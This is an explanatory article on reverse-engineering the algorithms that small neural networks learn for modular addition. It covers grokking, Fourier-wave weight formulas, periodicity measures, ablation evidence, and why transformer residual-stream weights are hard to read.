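# Reverse-engineering learned algorithms in neural networks: reading weights and measuring outputs

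## What does it mean to explain what a trained network computes?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the program's answers match a set of examples. The trained network may answer correctly even though no one, including the people who trained it, can explain how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks produce their answers.

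Researchers have more complete access to a trained network than biologists have to a cell, but this access does not by itself give them an understanding of what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers have every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can repeat or alter any experiment exactly.

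Two programs can compute the same function (the same pairing of inputs with outputs) using different algorithms (different series of steps). For example, two programs might both add whole numbers from 0 to 4 modulo 5, which means keeping the remainder after division by 5, so that 3 + 4 gives 2. One stores a table of all 25 answers and looks up the entry for 3 and 4. The other adds the numbers to get 7 and, because 7 is at least 5, subtracts 5. The programs agree on all 25 possible inputs.

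Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect this distinction to the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to study any information-processing machine: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what physical machinery runs that algorithm. For a neural network, the third level is a long list of multiplications and additions. Researchers already know that list in full, but they don't know the algorithm.

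### The parts of a network

Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes, and they change with the input. The network's final outputs are the logits, one raw score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

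Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly, many thousands of times, in the direction that reduces the average loss on a set of examples called the training set. Researchers hold back other examples, the test set, to check whether the network generalises beyond the training set. Many also apply weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero.

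The simplest network in this literature is the two-layer multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron in its hidden layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. (Some authors call the same design a one-hidden-layer network, because they count layers of neurons and not layers of weights.) He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, write the whole network in one line:

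$$f(x,y)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_m\,\sigma(\langle h_x+h_y,\theta_m\rangle)$$

Here the vectors $h_x$ and $h_y$ represent the two input numbers, $\theta_m$ is the list of input weights of neuron $m$, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $\xi_m$ is the neuron's list of output weights, one per possible answer.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works on a sequence of symbols called tokens. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Its input is three tokens: the first number, the second number and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then bring information from the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the tokens. An MLP with 512 neurons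 transforms this information. The attention heads and the MLP both add their results to a shared running vector, the residual stream, which an unembedding matrix converts into 113 logits.

### Modular addition as a test case

Much of the detailed work on learned algorithms uses modular addition. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output $a+b$ modulo $p$. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of $p$ entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With $p=5$, the number 3 is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) stacks two such vectors, so the network takes $2p$ inputs and outputs $p$ logits. With $N$ hidden neurons, it has $3Np$ weights. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) uses a network of this shape with $p=97$ and 256 hidden neurons, which gives 74,496 weights between neurons.

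The one-hot encoding removes all arithmetic structure from the input. Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the vector for 3 is no closer to the vector for 4 than to the vector for 0. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares the task to a Sudoku, because the network sees part of a table of meaningless symbols and has to fill in the blanks. It also points out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime $p$ is the same task as adding modulo $p-1$ once the symbols are renamed, so a network that sees only symbols has no information about which operation produced the table.

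The task attracts researchers because it has only $p^2$ possible inputs, which is 25 for $p=5$ and 12,769 for $p=113$. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested on all the rest, so their test accuracy has no sampling error.

In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) argues for using tasks small enough to list in full as scientific instruments. With the whole table available, one can calculate the best test accuracy that any predictor could reach from a given training set. In one experiment on adding ten digits, Ootani removed whole rows of the table from training, and this ceiling fell from 1.00 with no rows removed to 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14 with one, two and three rows removed. Across 144 training runs, with networks of 12,000 to 50 million parameters, none significantly exceeded its ceiling. Comparing a network's accuracy with its ceiling therefore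 shows whether it missed anything it could have learned from the training set. The experiment scaled up only the networks, so whether the same quantities predict anything on tasks too large to list remains open.

Checking all $p^2$ answers shows which function a network computes, but not which algorithm it uses. The table program and the arithmetic program gave the same 25 answers using different algorithms.

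### Grokking

Modular arithmetic also became popular because networks trained on it can start to generalise long after they have fit their training examples. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible equations. It reached nearly perfect training accuracy in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. In the addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the jump came after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data.

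The network's function changes during the jump in test accuracy. Before the jump, it adds the training pairs correctly but mostly fails on others, as expected from a stored table with most of its entries missing. Afterwards, it also adds pairs that were not in the training data, so stored training answers cannot be its whole method. The accuracy curve does not show what the new method is or when it began to form. Some researchers have looked for progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before the jump.

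Grokking does not always occur, even on these tasks. Power and colleagues saw it mainly when the training set was close to the smallest size that allowed generalisation. With more data, the training and test curves rose at closer to the same time. The outcome of a single run is also fragile, so a claim that rests on one run deserves some suspicion. Ootani reports that changing only the computer's floating-point environment reversed whether the network grokked for 16–19% of random starting points, though the overall rate stayed about the same.

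Experiments have given conflicting evidence on whether grokking requires weight decay. Power and colleagues found it the most effective aid to generalisation that they tried, and Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their transformers without weight decay or similar regularisation. But Gromov obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, and Power and colleagues' million-step example also used no weight decay. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) studied a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which one input feature carries the answer and many others are noise. They proved that grokking can occur without weight decay, and that too much weight decay can prevent the network from ever reaching a chosen test accuracy. They also showed that learning curves of similar shape can have different causes. According to *Biologically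 Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), nobody had proposed a unified explanation of grokking as of August 2026.

Grokking is harder to define for a large language model. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains that such models see most of their training text only about once, and that researchers judge them on tasks quite unlike predicting the next word. The usual comparison of training accuracy with test accuracy therefore doesn't work. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used a substitute that tracks the model's exposure to particular phrases. They found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena, which does seem analogous to grokking.

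### The Fourier transform

Each hidden neuron of a modular-addition network has a list of $p$ input weights, one for each number from 0 to $p-1$. The Fourier transform rewrites such a list as a sum of waves. For a list of five numbers, the sum needs only a constant and waves of two frequencies, one completing a single cycle over the five positions and the other completing two.

We can measure how much of a wave a list contains by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. The example below uses the list 2, 0.618, −1.618, −1.618, 0.618.

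| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 2 | 0.618 | −1.618 | −1.618 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Wave with one cycle | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | |
| List × one-cycle wave | 2 | 0.191 | 1.309 | 1.309 | 0.191 | 5 |
| Wave with two cycles | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 | |
| List × two-cycle wave | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Multiplying the sums by 2/5 gives the strength of each wave as 2 for one cycle and 0 for two, so the five numbers are twice the one-cycle wave. For the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the same calculation gives 0.4 for both frequencies, plus a constant of 0.2, so a single spike is made up of the constant and both waves. These waves are cosines, which peak at position 0. A wave that peaks elsewhere also needs a second set of sums, using sines. Together, the two sets give the wave's strength and its phase, which is how far it has shifted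 along the list.

For $p=113$ there are 56 frequencies, and random weights would contain some of each. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network relied on only five, which they called its key frequencies. This structure is hard to spot in the original 113 numbers but easy to see after the Fourier transform.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose someone receives the two modulo-5 programs without labels and has to find out which is which. They could read the code and look for either a table or an addition. They could also run each program on 3 and 4 and watch its memory, where the number 7 appears only in the arithmetic program. A third method is to delete part of a program and see which answers change. Deleting one table entry spoils one answer, whereas deleting the subtraction step spoils all ten answers for inputs that add up to 5 or more. Comparing the intact programs' final answers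 would not help, because both programs give the same ones.

Evidence about neural networks comes in the same four kinds. Weights correspond to the code. They determine what the network does on every input, including untested ones, but they are rarely legible in raw form. Activations show which quantities are present during a computation, although a quantity can be present without the network using it. Ablation, which removes or replaces part of the computation, tests whether the network uses it. Outputs are the easiest to collect, and a network's outputs are more informative than those of the toy programs because its logits also show how strongly it scores each wrong answer. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle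 shortcut.

Most studies mix these kinds of evidence. Nanda and colleagues found waves in the weights and activations, checked that a formula made of waves reproduced the logits, and then ablated frequencies. Without the key frequencies, the network did no better than chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance. Ablation changes the inside of the network and measures the effect on its outputs, so it is neither purely reading weights nor purely measuring outputs. Researchers who contrast the two are describing a difference of emphasis.

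### When is an explanation good enough?

An explanation should be accurate, which can mean two things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. The table program is only a behaviourally faithful explanation of the arithmetic program, because it produces the same outputs in a different way. Accuracy is also not enough to make an explanation useful. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) grants that a list of every multiplication a network performs would be precise, causal and falsifiable, but such a list would be neither concise nor illuminating. A useful explanation has to leave something out, so we must decide how much error to accept in exchange for making it easier to understand.

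The components that an explanation names as responsible for a behaviour must also be shown to cause it. Ablating them should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should leave it mostly intact. Barez and colleagues treat these as tests of necessity and sufficiency, and recommend comparing the results with ablations of randomly chosen components. Without this comparison, a drop in accuracy may show only that removing any components harms the network.

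Passing such tests does not make an explanation unique, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about causal measurements. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies a fixed set of criteria, and reports tiny networks for which incompatible explanations all met the criteria. The paper leaves open whether this matters. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who wants to control a network, but probably not for someone who wants to know what the network really does.

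The remaining standard is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on untested inputs. Barez and colleagues propose showing people an explanation, asking them to predict the model's behavior on held-out inputs, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who have no explanation. This test is less useful for modular addition, where a researcher can run all $p^2$ inputs in moments. There, an explanation has to be tested on something else, such as the result of an ablation that nobody has tried. The test is more useful for language models, because nobody can list all their possible inputs, and the inputs that matter most for safety may be ones that no tester thought of.

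## How can an algorithm be read from the weights of a two-layer network?

In January 2023, Gromov published a formula for the weights of a two-layer network that does modular addition. A reader who knows school trigonometry can use it to follow two numbers through the network and see why the right answer gets the highest logit. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use the same weights.

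### A formula for the weights

The hidden neurons in Gromov's network square their input instead of applying ReLU, which keeps the algebra simple. Each neuron has three lists of $p$ weights: one for the first number $n$, one for the second number $m$, and one for the possible answers $q$. In the formula every list is a single wave, and the three waves in neuron $k$ share one frequency:

$$u_k(n)=\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}n+\varphi_1\right),\quad v_k(m)=\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}m+\varphi_2\right),\quad w_k(q)=\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}q+\varphi_3\right)$$

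The phases $\varphi_1$, $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$ differ from neuron to neuron. A one-hot input picks out one weight from its list, so neuron $k$ receives $u_k(n)+v_k(m)$. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for the three angles above, the neuron's activation is

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B)$$

Each input wave depends on only one of the two numbers. The network adds the numbers in the squaring step, which multiplies the two waves together. The product includes $\cos(A+B)$, whose angle depends on $n+m$.

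The second layer multiplies this activation by $\cos C$ for each candidate answer $q$. The product of two cosines equals half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum, so each neuron adds nine waves to each logit:

$$\tfrac12\cos(A+B-C)+\tfrac12\cos(A+B+C)+\tfrac12\cos(A-B-C)+\tfrac12\cos(A-B+C)$$
$$+\tfrac14\cos(2A-C)+\tfrac14\cos(2A+C)+\tfrac14\cos(2B-C)+\tfrac14\cos(2B+C)+\cos C$$

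Only the first wave is useful. Its angle is $\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}(n+m-q)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$. Setting $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$ removes the phases, and the wave then peaks at the right answer in every neuron, whatever the neuron's frequency. The other eight waves still contain phases. For example, $2A-C$ keeps $\varphi_1-\varphi_2$, and $A+B+C$ keeps $2\varphi_1+2\varphi_2$. If $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are random, these waves are positive in some neurons and negative in others, and they mostly cancel. With $N$ neurons, the useful waves add up to an amount proportional to $N$ at the right answer, while the leftovers typically grow only like $\sqrt{N}$. In a wide network this leaves

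$$\text{logit}_q\approx\tfrac12\sum_{k}\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}(n+m-q)\right)$$

The table shows this sum for 3 + 4 modulo 5, with each frequency from 0 to 4 counted once and the factor of ½ omitted.

| Candidate answer $q$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3+4-q$ modulo 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Frequency 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequencies 1 and 4, each | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
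| Frequencies 2 and 3, each | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Sum of all five | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All five waves peak together at 2, the right answer, and cancel everywhere else. One frequency would be enough to rank the answers correctly here, but the ranking would be fragile with a larger $p$. At $p=97$, a single wave gives the right answer a value of 1 and two of the wrong answers 0.998, so a small leftover from the other eight waves could reverse the order. Using many frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

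The random phases for the two inputs also need to be independent. He and colleagues' networks apply the same weights to both numbers, which forces $\varphi_1=\varphi_2$. The waves $2A-C$ and $2B-C$ then lose their phases too and produce false peaks at the answers $2n$ and $2m$. He and colleagues calculated that each false peak is half as high as the true one when the frequencies and phases are evenly spread. Such a network still answers correctly, but with a smaller margin.

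### Do trained networks follow the formula?

Gromov trained networks on addition modulo 97, using both plain gradient descent and AdamW, a variant that adapts its step sizes. The weights became approximately periodic in both cases. The combination $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$, which the formula sets to zero, clustered strongly around zero, and more tightly with AdamW. This is good evidence that the networks learned the method in the formula, because nothing in the training procedure refers to waves or phases.

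The formula also predicts that accuracy rises with width, because the leftovers cancel better. For hand-set cosine weights with random phases and squared activations at $p=97$, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports an average accuracy of 20% with 16 neurons, 62% with 32, 96% with 64 and 99.97% with 128. Gromov's trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the same formula with random phases. Training can adjust the phases of individual neurons so that the leftovers cancel more completely than they would by chance. Gromov's plots of the logit for the answer 6 are consistent with this. The formula left weak extra peaks wherever $2n$, $2m$ or $n-m$ equalled 6, but the trained network had only the peak for $n+m=6$.

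A theorem by Depen Morwani and colleagues partly explains why training ends up near this formula. As Liu and Lu (2026) restate it in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, the theorem covers networks with squared activations and at least $4(p-1)$ neurons. Any such network that maximises the margin consists of single-frequency cosines that obey the phase rule, and it uses every frequency at least once. The margin is roughly the gap between the right logit and the highest wrong one, for weights of a given size. The theorem doesn't explain how gradient descent finds these weights.

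Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) worked on that second problem in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, starting from the statistics of the training data. If the first number is fixed at 3, each answer is three places further along the list than the second number, so the table of answers is a set of shifts. Shifting a wave along the list doesn't change its frequency, so when the initial weights are small, the different frequencies in a neuron hardly affect each other early in training. Each grows at a rate that depends on its own strength in the neuron's three lists, and the one that gets ahead comes to dominate. As it grows, its phases move towards the phase rule. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same two patterns, one frequency per neuron and phases that add up, on the related task of adding pairs of numbers, with the first entries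 taken modulo 3 and the second modulo 5.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a network with one hidden neuron need not settle on a single frequency, so training a neuron on this task does not always produce the pattern. In wider networks, Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, found neurons with non-periodic weights at $p=27$, although the network generalised, and saw an apparent contradiction with Gromov. But a network can contain neurons that don't follow the formula and contribute little. In the ReLU networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, silencing all the weakly periodic neurons changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

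### Tasks with and without a formula

The derivation still works if we replace $n$ and $m$ with any functions of them, so Gromov could also write down weights for tasks such as $n^2+m^2$. It also extends to invertible functions of the sum. When the function is not invertible, the formula gives an incomplete answer. For $(n+m)^2$, most squares have two square roots modulo $p$, and the formula is only about 51% accurate.

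Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication, although networks could learn it. Gromov also had none for $n^2+nm+m^2$, which networks learned to about 97% accuracy, or for $n^3+nm^2+m$, on which test accuracy never rose above 1% even with 90% of the table in the training set.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) supplied the missing formula for multiplication. It replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so these numbers have logarithms 0, 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying 3 by 4 then means adding their logarithms, 3 and 2, to get 5. Logarithms here add modulo 4, so the result is 1, which is the logarithm of 2. This matches direct multiplication, since 3 × 4 = 12 leaves remainder 2 modulo 5. The weights are therefore the same cosines as before with the numbers in a different order, plus a separate neuron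 for zero, which has no logarithm. When the researchers reordered the weights of networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 by logarithm, they found that the weights were periodic.

The same paper combines hand-set multiplication and addition networks into larger ones that compute arbitrary polynomials. Ordinary training fails on some of these polynomials, even though suitable weights exist, at least in a deeper network. The paper conjectures that a two-layer network can learn a polynomial to perfect accuracy if it has the form $h(g_1(n)+g_2(m))$, where $g_1$, $g_2$ and $h$ are any functions modulo $p$. Multiplication has this form, with logarithms for $g_1$ and $g_2$. The paper's experiments agree with the conjecture but don't prove it.

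### Measuring how periodic the weights are

With hundreds of neurons, it helps to have a number that replaces inspecting each plot. Gromov borrowed one from physics, the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which measures how far a list is concentrated on a few entries. For a list of weights with Fourier transform $\hat w$, it is

$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_\nu|\hat w_\nu|^4}{\left(\sum_\nu|\hat w_\nu|^2\right)^2}$$

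If the spectrum is flat, with all $p$ entries of size $c$, the numerator is $pc^4$ and the denominator is $(pc^2)^2$, so the IPR is $1/p$. The spike 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 has a flat spectrum with $p=5$, so its IPR is 0.2. At $p=97$, a flat spectrum has an IPR of about 0.01.

The IPR of a pure cosine is 0.5 or 1 depending on how frequencies are counted, so papers can report different values for identical weights. The Fourier transform in this formula has $p$ entries, and a cosine of frequency $k$ appears in two of them, $k$ and $-k$ (equivalently $p-k$), with equal magnitude $c$. Counting the two separately gives an IPR of $2c^4/(2c^2)^2=0.5$, while combining them into one entry gives 1. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives the formula's weights an IPR of 1, which is consistent with combining them. Wang and colleagues' sparsity score, a different measure, also treats the two frequencies as one.

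In Gromov's AdamW run, the average IPR rose slowly from the start of training, then faster around the jump in test accuracy. It kept rising after test accuracy reached 100% and levelled off somewhat below the value for the exact formula, so the trained network still contained some weight that the formula does not account for.

### Separating memorised answers from the rule

A high IPR shows that a neuron's weights are periodic, but not that the network needs them. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, tested this by training one network to both memorise and generalise. The network had 500 squared-activation neurons and was trained on half of the 9,409 pairs at $p=97$, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. It could fit these roughly 1,650 random labels only by memorising them. Without weight decay, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training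 set, wrong labels included, and the correctly labelled test set.

The IPRs of its neurons fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, in two different orders:

| Removal order | Corrupted training examples | Correct training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR first | Accuracy falls steadily | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high |
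| Highest IPR first | Accuracy stays high for longest | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

As low-IPR neurons were removed, overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, which was the share of training labels that were correct. The network had lost its memorised answers but still followed the rule. The two removal orders harmed different answers, so each serves as a control for the other.

The split is less clean when measured by loss. Doshi and colleagues noticed that the low-IPR neurons also help to cancel the formula's leftover waves. Losing this cancellation hardly changes accuracy, which depends only on which logit is highest, but it does change the loss, which depends on all the logits. In the network without weight decay, these neurons both memorised and cancelled leftover waves. IPR also doesn't measure how strongly a neuron influences the output. When Doshi and colleagues added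 batch normalisation, which gives each neuron an adjustable multiplier, the low-IPR neurons remained but training reduced their multipliers.

A follow-up suggests that the separation between neurons depends on the activation function. Liu and Lu trained ReLU networks at $p=113$ with corrupted labels and found that removing low-IPR neurons improved test accuracy only a little. Keeping every neuron but retaining only its strongest frequency worked much better, recovering near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. In these networks, the rule and the memorised labels share the same neurons but occupy different frequencies within them. The method requires knowing in advance that the rule is made of waves. Also, the two parts of the network do not add up exactly to the whole, because ReLU is nonlinear.

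Doshi and colleagues also examined one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks. They hypothesised that any network that learns modular addition first maps the numbers to periodic features and then combines these using some form of trigonometry. With more weight decay, the networks generalised better and the IPRs of the embedding weights rose. In transformers, adding attention heads also raised these IPRs, and tying the embedding to the unembedding lowered them. These measurements support the first half of the hypothesis but don't show what the later layers do with the periodic features. Other researchers had to reverse-engineer a transformer's computation to find that out.

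### ReLU networks and square waves

Practical networks rarely square their inputs, so it matters how much of this applies to ReLU. Gromov found by experiment that the cosine weights also work with ReLU but need a wider network. He and colleagues propose that this is because ReLU is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and the contributions from $x$ cancel across neurons when the phases are evenly spread. This leaves $|x|$, which is symmetric around zero, as $x^2$ is. They also trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions. The network still answered every question correctly with $|x|$, $x^2$ or $x^4$. Its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level for their modulus of 23, with $x$ or $x^3$, which have no symmetric part.

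ReLU networks do not always learn cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (March 2026) examined networks with 256 ReLU neurons trained at $p=97$ and found input weights closer to square waves. The weights were near either a high or a low value, with intermediate values only where the sign changed. The phase rule still held almost exactly for the strongly periodic neurons.

The paper then compared hand-built networks with cosine and square input waves, using random phases that obeyed the rule. All the networks in the table below have cosine output weights, and the figures are averages over 40 random draws.

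| Neurons | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square inputs | Squared activation, cosine inputs | Squared activation, square inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13.2% | 19.4% | 61.5% | 43.5% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 99.97% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

Square inputs work better than cosine inputs with ReLU, while the reverse is true with squaring. This may explain why training produces different shapes with the two activations, although the comparison measures only how well the finished weights perform. The paper also proves that all these ReLU constructions approach perfect accuracy as the width grows. The proof doesn't give a formula for the weights that ReLU networks actually learn, and Liu and Lu describe finding one as an unsolved problem.

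The learned shape is only approximately a square wave. A perfect square wave contains its main frequency, a wave at three times that frequency with a third of the strength, another at five times with a fifth, and so on. As the trained networks became wider, these ratios rose to 0.22 and 0.07, compared with 0.33 and 0.20 for a perfect square wave, so the learned shape lies between a cosine and a square wave. He and colleagues found that cosines fitted their ReLU weights almost perfectly. They used a different set-up, with a modulus of 23, 512 neurons, shared weights for the two inputs, and training on the whole table. In the March 2026 experiments, the roughly square shape appeared at every width from 96 to 512 and every modulus from 61 to 149, so width alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

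That paper also trained networks with 30% of the training labels corrupted, and they got only 0.40% of the held-out pairs right, which is worse than guessing. The paper extracted just the main frequency and the three phases from each neuron, then rebuilt the networks with ideal square input waves and cosine output waves. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. The same procedure applied to random weights scored about 1%, or chance, so the rebuilding step does not supply the algorithm by itself. The right frequencies and phases were already present in the trained weights, although the outputs did not reveal them. This does not mean that the original networks were answering by the rule, since nearly all their answers on held-out pairs were wrong.

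The extraction procedure also fails on networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. These networks learned the task to 99.6% accuracy, but their rebuilt versions scored 0.8%. The phases in the original networks obey the sum rule only up to half a turn, which the procedure does not account for.

### Waves in a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each token. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one with a hidden state of 256 numbers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the addition table. Six frequencies dominated the embedding, the hidden states and the unembedding. Other training runs used between six and eight, whereas the two-layer networks above used all the available frequencies.

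Rangamani used singular value decomposition to break the unembedding matrix into independent components. Only 12 components mattered, and they formed six pairs that each matched one frequency, as expected if the network uses a sine and a cosine for each. The final hidden state, measured along these components, fitted waves in $a+b$ with errors between 0.3% and 1.7%.

To test whether the network used the frequencies, Rangamani removed them from the unembedding. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them cumulatively had a very different effect:

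| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.885% |

The last figure is exactly chance, 1 in 113. Someone who had removed only one frequency at a time could have concluded that none of them was important. When one frequency is removed, the others compensate, so a network may still use a part even if ablating it has no effect.

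This clean control worked only at the unembedding. In the earlier matrices, individual components mixed several frequencies, and removing one frequency also weakened others.

### Why these weights are readable

A two-layer network is readable because each neuron connects directly to inputs and outputs with known meanings. Each input weight corresponds to a particular number and each output weight to a particular answer, so a researcher can plot the weights against those numbers and look for a pattern. With only one hidden layer, no later component can reverse or reuse a neuron's output, so its three lists of weights describe everything it contributes to the logits. The middle matrix in Rangamani's recurrent network is harder to read because it connects hidden numbers to other hidden numbers.

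Someone who knows the meanings still needs a good guess about the pattern. The weights for multiplication are as regular as those for addition, but the regularity is visible only after ordering the numbers by their logarithms.

The formula can remain useful in larger models. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a model trained on arithmetic problems with several steps and found that one neuron in its second layer matched Gromov's predicted pattern for frequency 11 almost perfectly. The researchers compared the pattern with the neuron's inputs across all pairs of numbers instead of its raw weights, because a neuron's weights in that position no longer line up with the numbers 0 to $p-1$.

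## Why does the residual stream make a transformer's weights hard to read?

Most weights in a transformer connect a component to the residual stream, rather than to a particular number or answer as in a two-layer network. In Nanda and colleagues' addition transformer, each MLP neuron has 128 input weights, one for each entry of the stream. A researcher can plot these weights but has no labels for them, because nobody chose what the 128 entries stand for.

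### Reading from and adding to one vector

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and all the layers exchange information through it. Leaving out normalisation, biases and position information, a one-layer transformer computes the following at each position in a text:

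$$x^{(0)}=W_E\,t$$
$$x^{(1)}=x^{(0)}+\sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\sum_j A^h_j\,x^{(0)}_j$$
$$x^{(2)}=x^{(1)}+W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x^{(1)})$$
$$\text{logits}=W_U\,x^{(2)}$$

Here $t$ is the one-hot vector of the current token, $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the embedding and unembedding matrices, and $j$ runs over the current position and all earlier ones. Attention head $h$ scales the vector at each position $j$ by the attention weight $A^h_j$, reads from it with $W_V^h$, and writes the result with $W_O^h$. The MLP reads with $W_{\text{in}}$ and writes with $W_{\text{out}}$.

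Each component adds its output to the stream without overwriting what is there, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the heads and the MLP. A component can delete earlier information only by adding the negative of that information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

### Changing the coordinates

In a small example, the stream has only two entries. Units 1 and 2 write to it, and units 3 and 4 read from it. The columns of $W$ show what units 1 and 2 add to the stream when they are active. The rows of $R$ show how units 3 and 4 weight the stream's two entries.

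$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad RW=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

When unit 1 is active, the stream holds (2, 1). Unit 3 adds the two entries and unit 4 triples the second, so both get 3.

Now suppose that the stream stores the same information differently, with the second entry added to the first. The matrix $G$ makes this change and $G^{-1}$ undoes it:

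$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad GW=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad RG^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Unit 1 now writes (3, 1). Unit 3 reads only the first entry and unit 4 triples the second, so both still get 3. The product $(RG^{-1})(GW)$ equals $RW$, so the two versions give the same output for every input.

The individual weights differ between the two versions. Unit 2 originally did not write to the first entry of the stream, but now it writes to both entries. Unit 3 originally used both entries, but now it ignores one. Someone who took a zero weight to mean "not connected" would describe the two versions differently, although they compute the same thing.

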